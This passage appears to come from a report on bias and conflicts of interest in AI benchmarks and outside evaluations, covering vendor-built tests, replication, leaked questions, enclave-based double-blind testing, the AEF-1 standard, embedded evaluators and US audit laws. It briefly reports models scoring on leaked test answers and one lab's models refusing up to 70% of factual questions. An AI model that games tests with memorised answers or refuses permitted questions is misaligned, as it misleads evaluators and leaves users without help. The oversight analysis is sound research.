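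A competitor could mislead readers with accurate scores. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same open model through three hosting companies, and it scored 26, 62 and 68. The first host accepted only four images at a time, although some tasks needed thirteen, and the second cut off long answers. A competitor that wanted to embarrass the model's developer could have published only the 26. The researchers published all three scores and used the 68 in their main comparison.

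They also declined to name an outright winner, because the top two systems were only 0.97 points apart and the uncertainty was much larger. Excluding failed responses would have put a different system first. These are signs of careful work, but outsiders can't inspect the private questions to see whether they favour a particular kind of product.

### When two labs test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. The tests covered general behaviour, such as whether a model would help with misuse, rather than safety in a particular sector. Each company switched off some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests.

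In the exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported some results that favored the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, though it was more worried that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but also made more false statements.

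A company could have made itself look good by reporting only refusals or only errors. Publishing both rates lets users decide which matters more to them. A legal-aid office might prefer a chatbot that refuses when it is unsure, while someone with no other source of help might want an answer with a warning.

Testing each other may have encouraged both companies to be fair, because each knew the other could publish an unflattering result in return. It might equally have encouraged them to go easy on each other. These effects can't be separated, because the companies didn't also test each other without the prospect of a reply. Two vendors of counselling chatbots could try something similar, but they might both prefer not to test a weakness their products shared.

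### From individual cases to a rate of bias

These cases show that interested parties have had opportunities to influence AI benchmarks. Meta published the best of many versions, a lab paid for a benchmark and readers learned of the funding only later, and a vendor advertised its score on a rubric it had written. None of the cases shows that a biased benchmark harmed a patient, and several of the benchmarks exposed weaknesses that developers could fix.

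The cases also cannot show how common bias is, because they are not a random sample. People write about a benchmark when it attracts attention or when its builder publishes enough to criticize. Spring Health has released the code, conversations and clinicians' ratings for VERA-MH, so outsiders can find far more faults in it than in a secret test that a vendor describes in one line of a brochure. If companies conclude that openness only brings criticism, they may publish less.

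OpenAI's and Spring Health's products did best on the benchmarks those companies built, but they may just be good products. Researchers could better estimate how often this happens by listing every benchmark that companies published in a given year, including those that attracted no attention. They could then compare how each company's product ranked on its own benchmark and on tests of similar skills built by others, using the same version of the product and the same tools. One product ranking first on its maker's benchmark and fourth on other tests wouldn't prove much, but the same pattern across 50 companies would be good evidence of funding bias.

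## Repeating and checking a benchmark independently

A buyer who doubts a company's benchmark score might ask for independent replication, in which people with no stake in the result repeat or reanalyse the evaluation. They can do this in at least four ways, which expose different problems. Suppose a company reports that its counselling chatbot responded safely in 95 of 100 simulated conversations with suicidal users.

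| Check | What the outsider does | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the same 100 cases on the same chatbot | A misreported score, a lucky run or undisclosed settings |
| Rescoring | Asks other clinicians or LLM judges to grade the saved conversations | Lenient or biased grading |
| New items | Writes 100 new cases to the same specification | Training on the test, or cases easier than the specification implies |
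| Outcome check | Compares scores with what happens to real users | A test that measures the wrong things |

### What each check can miss

When independent researchers rerun a benchmark and confirm a vendor's score, the vendor can advertise that confirmation. But, as the economic models showed, a rerun can't reveal bias in the choice of which harms to test, because it repeats that choice.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Models A and B can each solve half of the tasks in a field, but the benchmark's builder keeps only the tasks that A solves and B fails. A then scores 100% and B scores 0%. Rerunning the benchmark would give much the same result, but on new tasks from the whole field, both models would score about 50%.

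New test items help only if the specification covers the right cases. If it covers all users at risk of suicide but the vendor wrote only obvious cases, an outsider who adds subtler ones may find that the model scores lower. If the specification asks only for open statements of suicidal intent, new items written to it will miss the same users as the old ones.

Rescoring can produce a different result even when nobody is biased. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the builder of a mental health benchmark said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of grading to get acceptable agreement. Another builder thought a benchmark should keep such disagreements, because people in different places have different ideas of safety.

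If outside clinicians gave the vendor's chatbot 85 and the vendor's graders gave it 95, the clinicians might simply have a stricter idea of harm. But if both groups also graded a competitor's conversations and disagreed only about the vendor's chatbot, bias would be a more likely explanation.

An outcome check can expose a biased choice of harms, because users can suffer a harm whether or not the builder listed it. Hospitals could check Epic's sepsis model this way because their records show which patients developed sepsis. A counselling chatbot's vendor seldom learns what happened to a user afterwards, and serious harm is probably rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two chatbots at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

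conversations with each chatbot = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. If one chatbot seriously harms a user in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the other in 2, that comes to about 235,000 conversations with each. Someone would also have to follow up the users.

### A drug trial with two opposite conclusions

Medicine has a well-known example of researchers reanalysing existing data, though it applies to AI only by analogy. A 2001 article on Study 329, a trial of GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents with major depression, concluded that the drug was generally well tolerated and worked significantly better than a placebo.

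In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial's raw data and reached the opposite conclusions, as Hughes and colleagues recount. Paroxetine was no better than a placebo on any outcome the trial had specified in advance, and it could have serious side effects, including self-injury and suicide. By then, doctors had been prescribing it to adolescents for years. Hughes and colleagues say the company had manipulated the data, but the original conclusions would have been just as wrong if it had made honest mistakes.

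Le Noury and colleagues rechecked the trial without new patients, using its data and a list of its planned outcomes. An outsider could recheck a chatbot's test results with the saved conversations and the vendor's original test plan, but not with a single published total.

A reanalysis can also go wrong if data are missing. Early results from company-funded trials suggested that Roche's flu drug Tamiflu reduced hospitalizations and serious complications, and governments stockpiled it. According to Hughes and colleagues, a Cochrane review later found that 60% of the patient data from the late-stage treatment trials had never been published. The drug looked less effective against complications once the reviewers included those data.

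Reanalysis should be easier for chatbots than for drugs in one respect, because a transcript records everything the chatbot said to the user. But the reanalysis of Study 329 came 14 years after the original article, and a vendor might replace a chatbot many times in that period.

### A depression questionnaire tested by its developers and by others

Outsiders can also check whether a measuring tool works as well for them as for its developers. Researchers developed the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, with a grant from the drug company Pfizer. In *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017) collected studies that compared the questionnaire's results with standardized diagnostic interviews. They separated studies done by teams connected to the developers, or in some cases to Pfizer, from studies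 done by other teams.

| Scoring method | Depressed people found, connected teams | Depressed people found, other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic rules applied to the answers | 77% (7 studies) | 48% (20 studies) |
| Total score of 10 or more | 87% (5 studies) | 76% (26 studies) |

Both groups ruled out depression in 94% of people who did not have it when using the diagnostic rules, and in 87% or 88% when using the total score, so the connected teams did not find more cases simply by classing more people as depressed.

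The groups also differed in ways unrelated to loyalty to the questionnaire. Among the studies using the diagnostic rules, all five translations used by connected teams were appropriate, compared with six of the eleven used by other teams. Connected teams were also more likely to hold the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, before a patient's depression had much time to change.

Manea and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. The difference remained when they compared only studies that used the same type of interview, and when they left out studies with inadequate translations. But they had too few connected studies to test whether those teams had left poor results unpublished. They concluded that they could neither establish nor rule out that the teams' allegiance had an effect.

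The PHQ-9 results are another reason for outside clinicians to repeat Spring Health's validation of VERA-MH, but they don't show that the company's figures are too high. Developers may get better results partly because they know how to use their own tool. A clinic without that knowledge might still find a lower figure from outsiders more useful.

### Can outsiders rerun AI benchmarks?

*BetterBench*, a 2024 assessment of 24 AI benchmarks, found that most did not let others easily replicate their results. Benchmarks released since then may be better. VERA-MH, which has public code and costs little to run, shows that a company can make its own test easy to repeat.

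Builders also have little reason to maintain a test after publishing it. Li and colleagues interviewed five builders of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because the work was expensive or brought them little benefit. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it.

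The builders who worked in industry assessed their own companies' products with internal tests, user logs and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, rather than with published benchmarks. Companies can adapt those methods quickly to new problems, but outsiders rarely see them. Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the whole field, but their answers suggest that a benchmark can stay in use long after its builder has stopped checking whether it works.

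### Public questions leak, and private ones are hard to check

Publishing the questions lets anyone rerun or criticize a test, but models may then learn the answers in training, sometimes without their developers intending it. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, filled in hidden answers from a popular multiple-choice test 57% of the time, well above chance. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports other research suggesting that leaked questions raise scores more for larger models. If so, leaks may favour the big labs over small vendors.

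One of the builders Li and colleagues interviewed thought a question stayed valid only until he shared it with someone. He estimated an expiration date for each question set he published and budgeted to replace it.

Keeping a benchmark's questions private slows their leaking, but readers must then rely on the builder. They can't check, for example, whether a suicide test includes veiled hints. Iterate.ai's private questions raise the same problem. Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner of a private benchmark alone controls who may take it, when it changes and how it is scored.

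Private questions may not stay private during the test. An evaluator usually reaches a company's model through an API, a connection to the company's computers, so the company receives every question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, while the organizers withheld their fully private questions.

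### Neutral holders, rotation and supervised tests

One solution is to have an organization other than the vendor hold the questions and run the test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, does this with AILuminate, a general safety benchmark. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) reports that AILuminate's first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, with more in reserve. The official test uses 12,000 confidential prompts, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

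Members of MLCommons' working groups helped define the hazards but did not generally see the prompts, according to Trask and colleagues. That makes it harder for a member to leak prompts to an employer, but members can still influence which hazards count.

Government agencies can also keep test questions private. In July 2026, NIST launched AITE, a program that tests volunteers' models on data it keeps out of training (NIST, 2026). Its first three tasks cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST, so the program doesn't yet test counselling or legal chatbots.

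The holder can let readers check part of its work without publishing questions that are still in use. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that it first publish a hash of the test, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a question. When the holder later releases some of the questions, readers can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals. The hash proves only that nobody changed the test, but readers can judge for themselves whether the released questions were fair.

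Replacing some questions in every round also limits leaks. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of new questions right, but 95% of questions it has seen in training. If every question has leaked, it scores 95%. If the holder replaces a quarter of them and the rest have leaked, it scores

0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 70 = 88.75%

The replacement has removed only a quarter of the inflation, but the holder can now see a 25-point gap between scores on the old and new questions. If the new questions are no harder, that gap is strong evidence of a leak. The holder can also give the retired questions to researchers, who can look for omissions. However, scores from different rounds are harder to compare, and someone has to keep paying for new questions. MLCommons expects even AILuminate to become less useful over time without such upkeep.

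Wohnig and colleagues also want to test AI systems under conditions like those of a supervised school exam. Each system would run in the same sealed environment, and the organizers would log and digitally sign every question and answer. If the organizers also published every attempt, a vendor could no longer test ten versions and report only the best. The organizers would also need a way to confirm that the vendor sells the same version it entered. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. Wohnig and colleagues are promoting their own exam platform, PeerBench, so they stand to benefit if buyers want such exams.

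### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Even in a supervised exam, one side has to share something secret. Either the evaluator sends its questions to the lab's computers, or the lab hands over its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work and are expensive to produce. A group that included Google and AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, tried to avoid both in a trial announced on 27 August 2026.

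The trial used a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud company running the machine shouldn't be able to read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The enclave's chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check it before they send anything.
2. The lab uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, each with the code needed to use them.
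3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, covering self-harm, hate speech, cyberattacks, violent crime, and weapons, including chemical and biological ones. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately ran its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. AVERI graded its results alone, took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). No safety score was made public.

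In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper is more cautious. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because Google could not practically rebuild the model's software from open components. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. There is no sign that Google saw any prompts, but AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing to some extent. Half of the technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others come from organizations that took part in the pilot.

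The method also needs to work on larger models. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The 2026 trial protected real secrets, but its model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current secure computing is typically impractical for the most powerful models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% and say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

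Those obstacles could be greater for sector-specific products. A counselling company that rents its model from a lab has no weights to upload, so the lab would have to take part too. Hospitals may find secure testing more immediately useful, because their test cases can contain patient records. MLCommons' MedPerf platform already lets researchers evaluate medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution that holds it.

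Even a perfect enclave can't ensure that the questions are well chosen. The public could see neither the prompts nor the score from AVERI's test, so a clinic could not tell whether the self-harm prompts resembled its patients' conversations. Evaluators could let clinicians with no stake in the product read the questions in confidence and publish an opinion on what the questions cover. Evaluators could also release the questions after retiring them. That might be too dangerous for prompts about biological weapons, but it would be much less risky for most simulated counselling conversations.

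## Conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators

Outsiders who check a vendor's test may also have a stake in the result. They might own shares in the vendor, hope for a job there, or need its permission to run the next test. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard meant to limit such conflicts. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Other founding members include RAND and AVERI. Dave and colleagues note that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

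### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Some conditions concern resources. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator must at least be able to ask the system open-ended questions, and should ideally be able to examine its inner workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore the system, which takes longer than running a fixed list of questions.

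Other requirements concern money and control. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company whose system is being tested, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including shareholdings and current jobs.

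SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped write the standard, describes how it meets these conditions. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it never accepts money that depends on the result, and it states in its public reports whether it received funding. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing. Developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

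AEF-1 allows a company to pay for its own evaluation. As in the credit-ratings model by Bolton and colleagues, a fixed fee alone would not stop the company from hiding a result it disliked. The company can't hide the result if the evaluator publishes its own report. But the evaluator may still want the company's next contract, and a fixed fee for this evaluation doesn't guarantee that future fees won't depend on its findings.

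### Where Transluce gets its money

Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to satisfy requirement 2.3 of the standard. Transluce accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. It owns no shares in AI developers. People who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in one, may not evaluate that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse, partner or dependent.

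Transluce may take money from AI developers, including for evaluations, but it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. In 2025, it received 6% of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. It received nothing from developers as organizations.

People at two labs supplied 38% of the income of Transluce, which tests those labs' models. All the gifts were unrestricted, so the donors couldn't direct the work, but they could decide not to give again. The donors probably hold shares in their employers, in which case Transluce's income also depends partly on how well the labs do. The direction in which this might bias the results is harder to determine, because donors to an organization that investigates AI labs may well want it to find problems.

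The percentages also leave out some donors, because Transluce counts someone as a developer employee only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. An engineer who left Anthropic last year with very valuable shares wouldn't be counted in the 32%, and neither would an outside investor.

The policy's definition of "AI developers" is a more serious limitation for sector-specific tests. It covers companies that build leading general-purpose models, such as Google and Meta, but not a company that builds a counselling chatbot on someone else's model. Donations from that company's staff wouldn't count towards the published percentages, and a Transluce employee who owned shares in it wouldn't automatically have to step aside. Transluce might still require her to, because staff must report potential conflicts of any kind. An organization that tests products for one sector could copy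 most of this policy, but it would need to add that sector's vendors to the definition.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are much less independent than they appear. He first criticized their funding and staffing in a post of 28 November 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. People involved with the Forum referred him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* on 3 December and complained that AEF-1 ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

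The checklist has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the system provider or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gives two real examples of potential conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, recently assessed Anthropic. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR answered no when asked about simultaneous employment. A co-author of Transluce's mental health report, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to OpenAI's own safety report on that model.

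He is right about the checklist, but Section 2.4's general rule is broader. A possible job at the company under test is clearly a potential conflict, so an evaluator who concealed one would break the standard even after answering every checklist question correctly. METR disclosed it in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The weakness is that evaluators have to recognize their own conflicts, and a list of specific questions may encourage them to think that nothing else counts.

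Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is stronger. Section 2.2 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't mention that company's rivals. OpenAI could control an organization that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI owned. Likewise, a counselling vendor could own the firm that tests a rival's chatbot. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an evaluator in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 wouldn't expressly forbid such control.

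AEF-1's rules about shares cover a spouse, partner or dependent. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and then sets up an organization that evaluates the company. The specific questions would not reveal the connection, though the general rule would if he thought to mention her. Adding siblings to the list would fix this case, but any list will leave out some relationships. In such a small field, a rule that excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues at a lab might leave few people who could do the work.

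The imaginary evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes real evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure, and he is largely right, because the standard applies to evaluators and not to the company that decides who gets access next year. Adan and colleagues make the related criticism that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access. An evaluator could disclose that it hopes to return, but readers would learn little because nearly every evaluator could say the same.

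Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that evaluators don't have to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Transluce goes somewhat beyond the standard by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from lab employees, but this doesn't cover outside investors. He asks how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the companies' inspectors. The comparison is a good argument that such funding could reduce public trust in evaluators, but it doesn't show that their findings are wrong.

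### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work in their offices. These "embedded" evaluators would have access much like an employee's, so they could follow a model through training and talk directly to staff.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of Vals AI. The letter goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. For example, it states that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, and that their funding should continue even when their findings are unflattering.

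Some of these protections would have to go into a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, because a company could otherwise restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying. Such an agreement helps with the current review, but the company can still choose a different evaluator for the next one.

### Anthropic and Accenture

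On the same day as the Forum's letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better.

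The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture. The companies would form an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and Accenture would give tens of thousands of its developers access to Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, that the companies launched together. In an earlier collaboration with Amazon, they planned to train more than 1,400 Accenture engineers to use Anthropic's models.

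| Condition in the Forum's letter | The Accenture arrangement |
|---|---|
| No AI lab owns or governs the evaluator | Appears to meet it |
| No other significant commercial business | Does not meet it |
| No payment or reward that depends on the findings | No sign of a contingent fee, but Accenture profits when clients adopt Claude |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio |
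| Public findings, with limited redactions | Unsettled: Anthropic says no reporting standards exist yet |
| Protection from retaliation | Harder to ensure, because Accenture has other Anthropic business to lose |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's |

The letter doesn't define "significant", and Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's business. But a dedicated business group and 30,000 trained staff are hard to call insignificant. A damaging report on Claude could also make Accenture's Claude-based services harder to sell.

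Anthropic applies a different test in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Under it, evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass that test and fail the Forum's, because a large company can do a lot of business with a customer without depending on it.

Accenture also sells the products of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. It announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before a similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). These interests might partly cancel out if Accenture were comparing Claude with ChatGPT, but not if it had to decide whether either was safe enough for a hospital, because it gains when clients buy either one.

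Anthropic chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI. That knowledge could be very useful in a sector-specific test, because an evaluator that has never seen a hospital install an AI system may not know which mistakes nurses catch and which they miss. But a consulting company gets that knowledge by doing the kind of business the letter warns against.

### Disputes over what to publish

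METR had already been working inside Anthropic when the Accenture deal was announced. From August to October 2026, it spent eleven weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

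Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. In the report, METR says it freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

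That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't check it. The Forum's letter would put a time limit on redactions and allow them only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" was much wider, though Anthropic might have been able to justify many of the same redactions under the letter.

METR could still publish its disagreements. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR had also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and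 considered a figure above 2 plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Even after the redactions, METR's access gave readers information they would otherwise have lacked.

A counselling vendor with the same redaction rights could withhold users' conversations to protect their privacy. That would often be right, but it would prevent other clinicians from regrading the conversations to check whether the evaluator had been too lenient. Simulated conversations would avoid much of this problem because they contain no real users' private information.

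### Friends, careers and shared beliefs

Unlike shares and salaries, an evaluator's friendships and beliefs mostly leave no records. Embedding evaluators could make these ties and beliefs more important, because evaluators will spend months working alongside the people they assess.

Bak-Coleman's first post maps connections among AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. For example, a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another organization he discusses, used to advise OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the map isn't exhaustive. It shows who could influence whom, but not whether anyone changed a result.

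Friendships and beliefs could bias a test in either direction, and people with similar views may overlook the same harms. If lab staff and evaluators both worry mainly about engineered pandemics, they may give little thought to a chatbot that tells an eligible family not to apply for food benefits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people.

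METR has a rule that could apply to non-financial conflicts. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A close friendship with the head of safety at the lab being assessed could fail that test. But METR's own staff apply the test, and people whose colleagues all share a belief may not realize that outsiders would find it strange.

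Some rules could address visible professional ties, such as past jobs. An evaluator could publish its staff's past employers, or make staff wait two years before they assess a company they used to work for. Fair pay might also help, since work that paid little or nothing might attract mainly people who already felt strongly about AI. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation.

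Evaluators can't recuse themselves from their own beliefs, so it may be more useful to choose evaluators who disagree. The Forum's letter asks companies to use several organizations and let them publish how their conclusions differ. A counselling test could likewise have one reviewer who thinks chatbots comfort lonely people and another who would ban chatbots from therapy. If both thought the rubric was fair, a clinic could have more confidence in it than if two like-minded reviewers did.

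### Rules that reach the builder

Most of these rules govern how evaluators run tests and report results. An evaluator can have plenty of time, full access and the right to publish everything, and still use a rubric that leaves out an important harm. The rules on control, payment, recusal and choice of methods affect how a test is designed only when the evaluator writes its own.

Suppose a nonprofit with no ties to any vendor runs VERA-MH on five counselling chatbots, including Spring Health's tool. The nonprofit could meet AEF-1's conditions on access and payment, and answer no to the question about its staff's employment. But Spring Health would still have chosen the harms, cases and scoring. Under Section 2.4's general rule, the nonprofit should disclose who wrote the test, but clinics would still have to decide how much to correct for that. The coin-jar experiments suggest that people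 find such corrections difficult.

The standard also fits benchmarks poorly because it focuses on the evaluator's relationship with the company under test, and a benchmark's builder may not know which companies will be tested. A clinician who writes a suicide-risk rubric this year could take a job next year with a vendor whose product scores well on it.

SecureBio's own rules go beyond AEF-1 and cover test items. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, compares models' scores on private and shared tasks, and doesn't give developers the answers. It also reports only summary scores, so developers can't see which tasks to work on. These rules protect a finished test from leaks, but they can't ensure that its builder chose the right tasks.

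Medicine has a conflict-of-interest rule that could guide people who build AI evaluations, though it applies to them only by analogy. Bak-Coleman cites a policy of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology under which a panelist's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with a product under discussion. A panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

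On a panel writing a counselling test, a vendor's employee could therefore explain how chatbots respond in a crisis, while other members voted on how many missed crises are acceptable. But the rule would work only with a formal vote, and many benchmarks are developed without one. The employee could also shape the result by writing the first draft, as can happen on standards committees.

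## Who pays and appoints the evaluator

Conflict-of-interest rules can stop an evaluator from owning a vendor's shares, but they usually leave the vendor free to choose the evaluator, pay it and hire a different one next year. Several US laws and bills keep that arrangement and add requirements for the evaluator, such as a government licence. Other proposals would let a public fund, a jointly funded institute or an insurer choose the evaluator.

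| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer; government can withdraw any licence | Developer, with redactions |
| Compulsory levy | Fund administrator | Companies, through the fund | Administrator or oversight body | Short public statement; full report stays confidential |
| Joint funding | Independent institute | Government and industry | Institute | Institute |
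| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Vendor, through its premium | Insurer | Perhaps nobody, unless the law requires it |

### Developers that hire their own evaluators

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

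The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. Because the developer writes the plan, an honest auditor could approve a company that fully follows a weak one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would go further for the largest developers. Each would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the plan itself was good enough. The IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for its licence, so the developer would no longer decide what the test measured. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer therefore couldn't hide a bad result from the department, although it could redact the public version. Commerce could overrule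 excessive redactions and order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. The bill was pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

California and Connecticut have passed schemes under which AI companies can choose whether to be independently assessed. The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit but need not accept its conclusions.

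The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each IVO proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure that risk. A company whose product passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, but not against the state's attorney general. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

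| Law or bill | Compulsory? | When | Harms | Could it cover a counselling chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, for large developers | From 2028 | Catastrophic | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for large developers | Not yet law | Catastrophic | No |
| California | No | IVO system due by 2028 | Any AI risk | Yes, if the vendor volunteers |
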